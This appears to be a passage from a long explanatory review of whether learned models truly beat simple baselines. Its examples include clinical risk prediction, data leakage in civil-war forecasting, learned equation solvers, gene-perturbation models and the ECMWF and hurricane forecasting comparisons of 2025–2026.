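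Small samples are only part of the explanation, because the learned models' lead is still usually a hundredth or two with tens of thousands of patients. The objection about variables is harder to answer. The median number of candidate variables was 19 in Christodoulou's review and 16 in Dhiman's, and people had usually chosen to record them because they already knew they mattered. Some teams then narrowed the list by testing each variable on its own, as Dhiman and colleagues found for 24 of the 52 models whose developers reported selecting variables before modelling. This hurts learned models in particular because, like the procedure in Cantrell's study, it tends to discard variables that matter only in combination. Both reviews, and Zhang's, excluded images, and none of the three tested what a learned model could do with a patient's complete record, including the doctors' notes.

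### Better data or a better model

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that researchers should stop debating models and improve their data. They write that clinical tables usually have small or moderate samples, a few meaningful variables with nearly linear effects, a yes-or-no outcome, and a lot of noise from errors, gaps and inconsistent measurement, all of which favour logistic regression. A more complex model cannot correct a wrong diagnosis code, and it may learn the error as a pattern. They want funders to pay for consistent definitions, careful curation and new kinds of variables, such as measurements from wearable devices.

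They also point out that the AUC does not show how unstable a model's predictions are. Two samples of the same size from the same population can produce models with similar AUCs that give the same patient very different risk estimates. The problem is worst in small samples, and regression is also at risk. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of logistic models for yes-or-no outcomes had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

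The article is a viewpoint and doesn't measure how much accuracy a hospital would gain from cleaner records compared with a better model. Other studies partly support it. Zhang and colleagues also call for better predictors, and in Cantrell's study, adding one well-chosen variable to a simple regression helped as much as using a complex model. But the article doesn't mention that if noise and a shortage of variables are what hold learned models back, cleaner and richer data should widen their lead and make the choice of model matter more.

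### What published results leave out

A team whose neural network fails to beat regression may never publish the result, and a review can include only published studies. Reviewers look for signs of this bias with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. Results from small studies vary more than those from large ones, but they should scatter evenly in both directions, so a gap on one side suggests that unfavourable results went unpublished. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of possible publication bias. Such bias would normally exaggerate the newer method's advantage, which makes the null results in these reviews more believable and the positive ones less so.

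Poor tuning is harder to correct for, because it affects both sides. In Christodoulou's review, at least half of the studies that used the common machine learning methods did not clearly report how they chose the settings. On the regression side, only seven of the 71 studies checked for nonlinear effects, and 63 did not mention interactions. Finding no difference between two poorly built models doesn't show which would perform better if specialists had built both.

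Grading studies for risk of bias is also less useful when almost all of them fail. Zhang's team used PROBAST+AI, a checklist of 34 questions in four areas, which rates a study as high risk if any one area is high risk. Almost all 90 studies were rated high risk, so the team, unlike Christodoulou, had no sound group to compare with the rest. Reviews vary in quality as well. *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence*, a review of reviews on bedsores, describes one that pooled 14 machine learning models and reported an AUC of 0.94, although 16 of its 18 studies had a high risk of bias. The assessors had critically low confidence in that review.

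Most studies also leave out calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the actual rates. This matters if, for example, a doctor treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Calibration was missing from 56 of the 71 studies in Christodoulou's review, and only 11 of the 62 in Dhiman's and a quarter of the 196 in O'Donnell's reported it.

Decision curve analysis measures how errors in the stated risks affect treatment. For a chosen risk threshold t,

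net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

If a model flags 300 of 1,000 patients at a threshold of 20%, and 120 of them have the event, its net benefit is 0.12 − 0.18 × 0.25, or 0.075. This is equivalent to finding 75 true cases with no unnecessary treatment. A second model with a higher AUC that overestimates risk might flag 500 patients to find 130 cases, for a net benefit of 0.0375. One of the 71 studies in Christodoulou's review and six of the 196 in O'Donnell's review calculated net benefit.

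## Re-analyses in which a reported advantage shrank or vanished

Reviewers can grade how a study compared two methods, but they rarely repeat the comparison. In the cases below, other researchers re-examined a reported advantage for a learned model, corrected one thing, and found that the advantage shrank or vanished. This section includes only such cases, so it can't show how often this happens. A fair count would also include advantages that held up, such as those on images and speech.

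### Leakage in predictions of civil war

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, searched for reviews that documented errors in fields that had adopted machine learning. They found 22 reviews from 17 fields, all reporting data leakage, which together identified 294 affected papers. The true number of affected papers is probably higher, because most of the reviewers did not check the code. The share of papers affected is unknown, because nobody counted the sound papers in the same way.

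Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | A team scores a model on the cases it trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | A program fills in missing values using the whole table |
| Choosing variables on all the data | A team keeps the columns that best match the outcome, test cases included |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
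| Variables that give away the outcome | Use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure |
| Training on the future | The test data come from before some of the training data |
| Related cases in both sets | Tissue images from one patient are in both |
| Unrepresentative test cases | A study of autism leaves out the borderline cases |

The third type can make pure noise look predictive. With 100 cases and 5,000 meaningless columns, the column that best matches the outcome will typically have a correlation of about 0.37 with it by chance. If a team picks that column using all 100 cases and only then sets some aside for testing, the column will usually seem to predict the outcome in the test cases too.

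Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed studies that predict civil war to see how leakage affects comparisons between models. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to relate the outbreak of war to conditions such as national income, poverty and democracy. Several later papers reported that random forests and boosted models predicted wars much better, in some cases almost perfectly. Of the 124 papers Kapoor and Narayanan found, 12 focused on predicting civil war, tested on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four had reported an advantage for complex models. After the errors were corrected, the complex models did no better than regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

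In three of these papers the leak came from missing values. Records of poor or unstable countries have many gaps, which researchers often use a program to fill with plausible numbers. If the program uses the outcome column to choose those numbers, a filled-in poverty rate becomes a clue to whether war broke out. One team filled in its training and test data together, and two others misused a dataset whose gaps had already been filled. The fourth team used stand-ins for the outcome as predictors. Leakage affected the regressions too, but flexible models fitted the accidental clues more easily. Political scientists had also designed the regressions to explain past wars rather than to predict new ones.

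Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty for their comparisons. One of them reported an AUC of 0.85 for a new model on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives in the paper.

### Learned equation solvers and slow baselines

Leakage exaggerates a new method's advantage by inflating its results, and a weak baseline does so by giving it a poor comparison. The clearest evidence on weak baselines comes from physics simulation, where researchers claim that machine learning is faster. Engineers describe moving fluids with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. A standard solver divides space into a grid and computes the flow in small time steps. To get results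 faster, a team can run such a solver many times, train a neural network on the results, and use the network for new cases.

A standard solver runs faster if its user accepts a larger error. In two dimensions, halving the number of grid points in each direction leaves a quarter as many points and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the solver runs about eight times faster. With a common type of solver, the error grows about fourfold. Going from 256 points per side to 32 therefore makes the solver roughly 512 times faster, with 64 times the error. A network that has this larger error and runs 500 times faster than the fine-grid solver offers no advantage, because the standard solver is about as fast and as accurate on the coarse grid.

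*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning beat the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim considered a comparison fair if it tested the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time and used an efficient standard solver for the equation in question. They passed the articles they were unsure about, and still found that 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. The 14 comparisons that seemed fair tended to report smaller gains.

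They then re-ran ten of the results against stronger solvers. These are six of them:

| Original article | Equation | Reported result | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fluid flow, two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Kochkov and colleagues | Fluid flow, two dimensions | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Lu and colleagues | Transport, one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
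| Wang and colleagues | Burgers' equation, one dimension | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Bar-Sinai and colleagues | Burgers' equation, one dimension | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer |
| Tang and colleagues | Poisson equation, two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The stronger standard solver won in seven of the ten cases, and in nine it was at least 100 times faster than the solver in the original article. Li's team, for example, had used a 64 × 64 grid, and McGreivy and Hakim replaced it with a different kind of solver on a 7 × 7 grid. Tang's network lost to LU decomposition, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations. The original speed-ups also left out the time spent producing the training data and training the network, which a user can recover only by solving many similar problems.

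The 79% is the share of comparisons that were unfair, not the share of results that would reverse. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose widely cited articles on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple boundaries, for which specialists have very fast solvers. A learned solver may do relatively better on problems with complicated shapes. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate.

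They did find good evidence that researchers leave out unfavourable results. A physics-informed neural network is trained to satisfy an equation without example solutions, and specialists know that it is much slower than a standard solver at ordinary simulation. In a random sample of 60 articles on such networks, only five mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that claimed a faster method. Someone who reads only abstracts would therefore see most of the reported speed gains but few of the cases where the network was slower.

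### Recommender systems

A recommender ranks films or products for each user from records of what all the users chose. One of the simplest ways to do it starts by measuring how similar two films are:

similarity(A, B) = (users who watched both) / √(users who watched A × users who watched B)

If 400 people watched A, 100 watched B and 50 watched both, the similarity is 50/200, or 0.25. A film's score for a user is the sum of its similarities to the films she has already watched.

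From about 2015, researchers published many neural networks for recommender systems and reported steady progress. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, took 18 of them from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, when tuned, often beat six of those seven. The team's longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, covered 12 reproducible networks published between 2015 and 2018. Nearest-neighbour formulas or linear models could outperform 11 of them, and no complex network was consistently better than the existing learned methods.

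Researchers had often tuned their own network but left the older methods at poor settings. Later teams then took those networks as the standard to beat, so a series of small gains over weak baselines looked like progress.

Some of the methods that held up, such as linear models with weights fitted to the data, are partly learned. The studies are therefore mainly evidence against unnecessary complexity.

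### Aftershocks: 13,451 parameters or two

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues published a neural network in *Nature* that predicted where the aftershocks of a large earthquake would occur. They divided the surroundings of each earthquake into cells and labelled each cell by whether it had at least one aftershock. The inputs were 12 quantities computed from the change in stress the earthquake caused in the cell. On earthquakes kept out of training, the network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the Coulomb failure stress change, the criterion seismologists usually used.

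*Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) describes a neural network with six middle layers of 50 units each. The network has 13,451 parameters: 12 × 50 weights and 50 constants in the first layer, 50 × 50 weights and 50 constants in each of the next five, and 51 in the output layer.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, fitted this instead:

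log-odds of an aftershock = β₀ + β₁ × log(sum of the absolute stress changes)

The two-parameter model had an AUC of 0.85. A version that used distance from the earthquake and the fault's average slip instead of stress had an AUC of 0.86.

The re-analysis did not lower the network's score, and the network's lead over the usual criterion was real, but that lead did not come from the network's size. The usual criterion measured stress in a way that ranks the cells badly, and a single better variable was enough to match the network. DeVries and colleagues had partly seen this. They reported that a few simple stress quantities, including the sum of absolute changes, each explained more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. So the network did help seismologists find which variable to use, but someone who only wants the predictions has no reason to prefer it to the regression.

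### Predicting the effects of changing a gene

The most active of these disputes is in cell biology. Laboratories can use a gene-editing technique called CRISPR to turn one gene in a cell up or down, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Drug developers would like to know the result for every gene in every type of cell, but the experiments are expensive, and 20,000 genes make about 200 million possible pairs. Several teams have built neural networks to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Some of these networks, including scGPT and scFoundation, were pretrained on measurements of millions of cells.

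Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models, five of them pretrained. The first task was to predict the effect of changing two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and the researchers tested them on the other half, with five random splits. The baseline simply added the two separate effects:

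predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − normal activity

All seven models had substantially larger errors than a baseline that added the separate effects of the two genes in each pair. Addition is hard to beat because genes rarely interact strongly. The researchers looked at 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs and found a clear departure from the sum in 5,035 of the 124,000 cases, or about 4%. None of the models found these exceptions better than a baseline that always predicted normal activity.

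The second task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that was absent from the training data. No network consistently beat either of two baselines. One baseline always predicted the average of the training results, and the other was a linear model that described each gene with ten numbers and estimated how these combine. A different linear model did consistently beat everything else. Its description of each gene came from experiments that had changed the same genes in another type of cell. Pretraining on measurements of ordinary cells helped only a little.

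Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of all the models to review their code, and kept the original code when one team's correction made its model worse. They also traced some of the earlier success to a weak baseline. The linear model in scGPT's comparison seems to have been set up to predict no change for any unfamiliar gene. Their study had only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups came to similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the leading networks. Csendes and colleagues found in *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* that the training average beat scGPT and scFoundation in most cases, and that a random forest using a public catalogue of gene functions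 beat them by a wide margin. The random forest is also a learned model, so the result is more about the models' inputs than about learning itself.

### The reply from model builders

Developers answered that the usual measures reward useless predictions. If 20 of 1,000 genes change by one unit, predicting no change for any gene gives a total squared error of 20. A model that predicts all 20 changes exactly, but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980 genes, has a total squared error of about 39. The prediction of no change scores better, even though it identifies none of the genes that changed.

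*Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that diluting real effects among thousands of unaffected genes also harms training, because a network can keep its error low by always predicting something close to the average. It proposes giving more weight to the genes that matter for each experiment. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues tested on 14 datasets whether each of 13 measures clearly separates a prediction built to be good from an uninformative one. Squared error often failed this test. On the measures that passed, deep learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and in some cases even the sum of separate effects.

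The objection has merit, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also used a correlation measure and looked at only the genes that changed most, with the same overall outcome. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber pointed out a flaw in the correlation measure in slides for an EMBL workshop (2025). Cells with any gene change differ from untouched cells in some common ways, so a model that has learned only these common differences scores well on every experiment. To remove this effect, *Systema* compares each prediction with the average changed cell instead. On ten datasets, its developers found that simple averages did about as well as three established models.

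Evaluation software can distort the scores it computes. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) noticed that many methods predict one average cell, which the software copies to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 real comparison cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large, so tiny predicted changes count as significant. On one measure, the choice of how many genes to score changed the winner in 87% of comparisons. After allowing for this, they ranked eight methods on six datasets, and the random forest with the catalogue of gene functions came first, ahead of the linear model and the networks.

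### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an open contest on this problem, and more than 1,200 teams submitted results in 2025. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines, and almost all did worse than the baseline on average absolute error. The winning team had found that neural networks alone were not reliably better than statistical baselines, so it gave its network the average activity of each gene as an input.

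The organisers made the 2026 task harder by asking teams to predict the effects of turning down 300 genes in cell types for which they had data only from untouched cells. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones. Such measurements already existed for almost all of the 300 genes. The sequencing company Illumina, which had a very large private collection of them, won with a score of 0.440. Two independent researchers came second with 0.335, using only public data from 128 studies. The third-placed team had a model pretrained on more than 37 million cells, but combined its output with results from earlier experiments and corrected it statistically.

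The leading models still had trouble capturing differences between cell types. When the same gene was turned down in different cell types, the predicted responses had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured responses. Experiments typically showed clear changes in a few dozen genes, while Illumina's model predicted changes in about 500.

Newer models do better against the simple baselines, though not on every measure. *OCCAM* (2026) reports that a new network distinguished the effects of different genes better than copying the measured response from other cells did (0.749 against 0.709 in one type of cell, 0.644 against 0.569 in another). The network led in five of 12 comparisons when the simple baselines were included. For one type of cell, all five networks tested had absolute errors at least ten times as large as those from predicting no change. In *The Delta Gap*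 (2026), a basic linear model beat every deep model compared on a standard dataset.

On December 1, 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a model trained on 564 million cells. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it recovered 49% of the signal that any model could achieve, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. That earlier model still did worse than the average, as the critics had found. CellGemma does better partly because it starts from the average and learns only how each response differs from it. The team also used it to screen 15,000 compounds by computer, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of the compounds it suggested made tumour cells easier for immune cells to kill. A simple average can't be used for such screening because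 it predicts the same response to every compound.

### A checklist for a claimed advantage

These questions take a few minutes with most papers:

- What is the simplest method in the comparison? Look for an average, a prediction of no change or a regression on one or two good variables, and check whether anyone tuned it.
- If the claim is about speed, did both methods reach the same accuracy, and does the cost include training?
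- Would any input be missing, or different, on the day someone needs the prediction?
- Did the researchers fill in gaps and choose variables before they set the test cases aside?
- Do the same people, places or periods occur in both training and test data?
- How many of the test cases had the outcome, and how wide is the uncertainty around the lead?
- Could a useless prediction score well on the chosen measure, and does the ranking survive a second one?
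- Has anyone outside the team run the code?

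## Weather forecasting: learned and physics-based models run side by side

A weather service avoids several of the problems on that checklist when it runs two models every day from the same starting data. Each forecast is recorded before the weather happens, so the outcome cannot leak into it. The baseline is also strong, whereas many learned equation solvers were compared only with slow solvers. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, describe the physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the gold standard of weather prediction. Since 2025 ECMWF has run its own learned model alongside it.

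### How each kind of model makes a forecast

A physics forecast begins with observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations. These leave gaps, so a procedure called data assimilation combines them with the model's most recent short forecast and gives more weight to whichever source usually has the smaller error. If the short forecast for a town is 20°C and is typically off by 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 22°C and is typically off by 1 degree, the combined estimate is 21.6°C. Meteorologists call the resulting estimate of the whole atmosphere an analysis.

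The model then applies equations for motion, heat and moisture to every box of a grid and moves the analysis forward in short time steps. One term in those equations describes how wind carries heat:

hourly change in temperature = −(wind speed) × (rise in temperature per kilometre downwind)

If the air gets 1 degree warmer every 100 km to the east and the wind blows from the west at 36 km/h, the temperature at a fixed point falls by 0.36 degrees in an hour. ECMWF's physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km wide, stacked in 137 levels. The rising air in a thunderstorm can be narrower than a box, so scientists write simplified formulas for its average effect.

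In a learned model, a neural network replaces the equations. Developers train it on past weather, usually ERA5, a reconstruction that ECMWF made by feeding historical observations into an older version of IFS. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes three such models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast moves in six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather combines networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. FuXi uses separate networks for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15, which limits the build-up of errors. Its training data covered 39 years at six-hour intervals, or about 57,000 states of the global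 atmosphere.

Learned models depend on physics models for their training data. Most also start their forecasts from a physics-based analysis, although the first models that forecast directly from observations have appeared (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*). The comparisons below test whether a network can predict how the weather changes better than the physics equations can. They don't show that a weather service could do without a physics model.

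The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the estimated starting conditions grow into large ones. Weather services therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a forecast ensemble. The IFS ensemble has 51 members and extends to 15 days.

### ECMWF's comparison of its two models

ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), began issuing operational single forecasts in February 2025 and ensemble forecasts that July. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's medium-range forecasts (up to 15 days ahead) have errors 5 to 15% smaller than those of IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, for most variables, both near the ground and higher up. For rain, the improvement is equivalent to up to a day of lead time, so a five-day AIFS forecast can be about as good as a four-day IFS forecast.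 AIFS is also substantially better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, but it tends to underestimate their strength.

IFS was improving at the same time. Upgrades at the end of 2024 produced its largest gain in skill in over a decade, including a 10% cut in its ensemble's errors for temperature and wind near the ground. ECMWF developed both systems, so it is also less likely to favor one than a company testing its own product.

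AIFS works on a coarser grid, with boxes about 31 km wide. Each covers roughly the area of 12 IFS boxes, so the grid can miss a narrow valley or the core of a storm. ECMWF calls IFS indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the ocean, ice and land.

Both systems changed on 12 May 2026, so these figures describe earlier versions. In its announcement, ECMWF (2026) says the new IFS has a revised formula for storm clouds that should stop simulated heavy rain from lingering in one place, and combines ocean, sea-ice and atmospheric observations in a single analysis. The second version of AIFS added forecasts of waves and snow cover. ECMWF reports that the single-run version forecasts waves substantially better in the medium range than the upgraded IFS, and snow cover closer to observations. The announcement gives no figures for either.

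Kocsis and Baran write that AIFS also produces a forecast ten times faster than the physics model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. These savings apply to making the forecast, and ECMWF still has to compute the analysis from which both models start.

### Wind at 9,246 stations

Kocsis and Baran found a case in which the physics model did better. They compared the IFS and AIFS ensembles' forecasts of wind speed ten metres above the ground, made one to 15 days ahead, with measurements from 9,246 weather stations. The forecasts ran from July to November 2025, and the last 79 days were the test period.

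Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which judges a whole ensemble at once:

CRPS = (average distance from the members to the observation) − ½ × (average distance between members)

Lower scores are better. If two members forecast 4 and 8 m/s and the wind turns out to be 8, the first average is 2. The second average, which also pairs each member with itself, is 2 as well, so the score is 2 minus half of 2, or 1. A single forecast of 6 m/s would score 2. The second average lowers the score when the members' forecasts differ, but spreading the ensemble too widely raises the first average by more than the second offsets.

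The raw AIFS forecasts had a CRPS about 4% worse than the raw IFS forecasts at every lead time. Both did worse than a much simpler method, which used the station's 50 most recent wind readings as the ensemble. A forecast for a whole grid box poorly represents the wind at a single station, and both ensembles were far too narrow.

Weather services routinely correct such errors with statistics. Kocsis and Baran used a standard method that turns the ensemble into a bell curve, cut off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative:

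- centre = a + b² × (ensemble mean)
- squared width = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

They estimated the four numbers for each station and forecast range from the previous 60 days. After this correction, IFS was significantly better only up to day 4 and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12, AIFS was very slightly ahead, but not significantly. A second correction method gave similar results, with a somewhat larger lead for IFS.

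Most of AIFS's deficit therefore consisted of regular errors that a fixed-form statistical model with four coefficients could remove. Kocsis and Baran suggest that AIFS's coarser grid may explain part of the deficit. The result seems to conflict with a study by AIFS's developers, which found the learned ensemble better at forecasting wind in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere, but that study used different months and stations. In late 2025, IFS was the better choice for raw wind forecasts at a single site. A wind-farm operator who corrected the forecasts for her own site would have noticed little difference beyond the first few days.

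### Hurricane tracks and hurricane strength

Hurricane forecasting adds human experts to the comparison. Every six hours the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast of each storm's position and strongest sustained wind, up to 120 hours ahead. After the season its staff compare the forecasts with a careful reconstruction of each storm. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, define skill as

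skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for forecasting a storm's track is a statistical formula that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no data on the surrounding atmosphere. A forecast's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the baseline's. If the baseline misses by 300 nautical miles and a forecast misses by 90, the forecast has a skill of 70%. In 2025, NHC's Atlantic track forecasts had skills of 52% at 12 hours and 72% at 48 and 60 hours, close to NHC's record highs.

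That season NHC's forecasters used learned models in real time for the first time. *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (Local 10, 2025) reports that the most useful was a Google DeepMind hurricane model trained on global weather data and 45 years of cyclone records. Michael Lowry, a Miami meteorologist who has advised NHC, gives preliminary figures for 2026 in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled the figures.

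| Storms | Track | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | DeepMind slightly better than NHC at 12 to 72 hours | NHC better than the models on storms that strengthened rapidly |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | DeepMind excelled at 48 to 120 hours, NHC beat nearly all other models | NHC about level with the best combinations of models |
| Atlantic, eastern and central Pacific, 2026, to 6 September | DeepMind up to 30% better than NHC at five days | DeepMind level with NHC, a combination called HCCA best |

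HCCA weights several models by their past performance and corrects their known biases. In the official 2025 report on the Atlantic, DeepMind's lead on track was small, and HCCA and the European physics model came close to DeepMind at four and five days. The lead looks much larger in 2026, but that year's figures include few Atlantic storms. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named Atlantic storms for the whole year and only one hurricane, Isaias, which formed in October, after Franklin's September tally. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026), so it probably supplied most of the evidence. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead of NHC on track in both oceans in mid-October. All the 2026 figures are provisional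 because NHC publishes its full verification of a season the following spring.

Isaias struck Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. The physics-based ensembles had favoured a weaker, slower storm that would land farther west and at least a day later. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service also predicted the track much more accurately than their physics-based counterparts. This analysis came from HurriLab, a company whose founder had led the National Hurricane Center's adoption of learned models, and a single storm is weak evidence of average performance.

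DeepMind's lead over NHC also needs some interpretation, because NHC's forecasters can look at DeepMind's output before they write the official forecast, so the two are not independent. The forecasters also deliberately accept some extra error, because models can swing back and forth every six hours and officials who have to order an evacuation need a forecast that changes gradually. Lowry describes DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, as jumping around far more than NHC's, although they had much lower track errors.

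Human forecasters still had an advantage in predicting storm strength. Rapid intensification, a rise in a storm's winds of at least 35 miles per hour within 24 hours, is one of the hardest things to forecast. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) shows that NHC detected more of these cases in the Atlantic than any model, and also scored best on an index that accounts for false alarms. For Hurricane Melissa, NHC's strength forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time and gave Jamaica almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. NHC's director told NPR that DeepMind's model forecast the track of Isaias best but was less accurate on its strength than NHC's blend of models (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

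AIFS did far worse on storm strength. Lowry describes its 2025 forecasts as essentially worse than a simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a small statistical correction that cut the error to about a third when the developers applied it to the 2025 storms. The correction so far covers only the single-run version, not the ensemble that hurricane forecasters prefer.

### Why squared-error training blurs extremes

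The weak storms have two likely causes. One is the coarse grid, and the other is the way developers trained the first learned models, which was to minimise the squared error. For an uncertain quantity Y and a single forecast f,

expected squared error = (variance of Y) + (mean of Y − f)²

The forecast cannot change the first part, so the best f is always the mean of everything that might happen.

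Suppose that a mass of hot air has an equal chance of reaching a city in five days, giving 41°C, or missing it, giving 31°C. A forecast of 36°C has an expected squared error of 25, while a forecast of 41°C has one of 50 because it is 10 degrees off half the time. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast 36°C, which will not occur in either case. If the city's record is 40°C, this forecast does not show that the record could be broken. Physics models don't have this problem, because a single run follows one course of events and gives either 31°C or 41°C.

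Averaging weakens forecast hurricanes in the same way. The strongest winds blow in a small ring around the eye, and if the eye might be in any of several places, the average of the possible wind maps has no strong ring anywhere.

Probabilistic training teaches a network to produce a range of plausible forecasts. GenCast, another DeepMind model, learns to turn random noise into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, so different noise gives different forecasts. WeatherNext 2, also from DeepMind, and the AIFS ensemble are trained to minimise the CRPS. In the example, an ensemble whose members all forecast 36°C scores 5 whichever outcome occurs. An ensemble with half its members at 31°C and half at 41°C scores 2.5, so training favours distinct, realistic forecasts.

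In *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*, Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues at ECMWF (2026) examined AIFS forecasts of two North Atlantic storms from 2025, Éowyn and Amy. AIFS predicted the storms' tracks and fronts well but smoothed out sharp contrasts and underestimated the strongest winds. The version with probabilistic training was more realistic, though some smoothing remained.

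### The dispute over record-breaking weather

The equations in a physics-based model still hold when a city breaks its temperature record. A learned model is trained on only a few decades of weather, and its skill might collapse in conditions missing from that data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this worldwide, and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Zhang's team listed the local records for heat, cold and wind between 1979 and 2017, then looked at later occasions when the weather broke them. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, compared with ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast. Their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, and Zhang's team concluded that learned models have a structural limit when they extrapolate.

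Critics objected that comparing the three learned models with the physics model on extremes largely compares two kinds of forecast. The learned models had trained on squared error or a similar loss, so their forecasts estimate an average of possible outcomes, while the physics forecast is a single possible outcome.

The other objection is that testing forecasts only on days that turned out extreme makes good forecasts look bad. A forecaster who knows that the next day's temperature follows a bell curve around 38°C, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, would give 38°C as a single forecast. On days that turn out hotter than 40°C, the average temperature is about 41.1°C, so the forecast looks 3.1 degrees too low. On days above 42°C, it looks 4.7 degrees too low. The error grows with the extremity of the event even though nobody could have made a better estimate of the average. Someone who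 forecasts 42°C every day would look excellent, because the test leaves out the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Wessel and colleagues show the effect within a single physics model. On record-hot days in 2022, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast was warmer than the average of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of cases, and so had a much smaller error. Both forecasts came from the same equations, so the ensemble average looked worse on those days only because it was an average.

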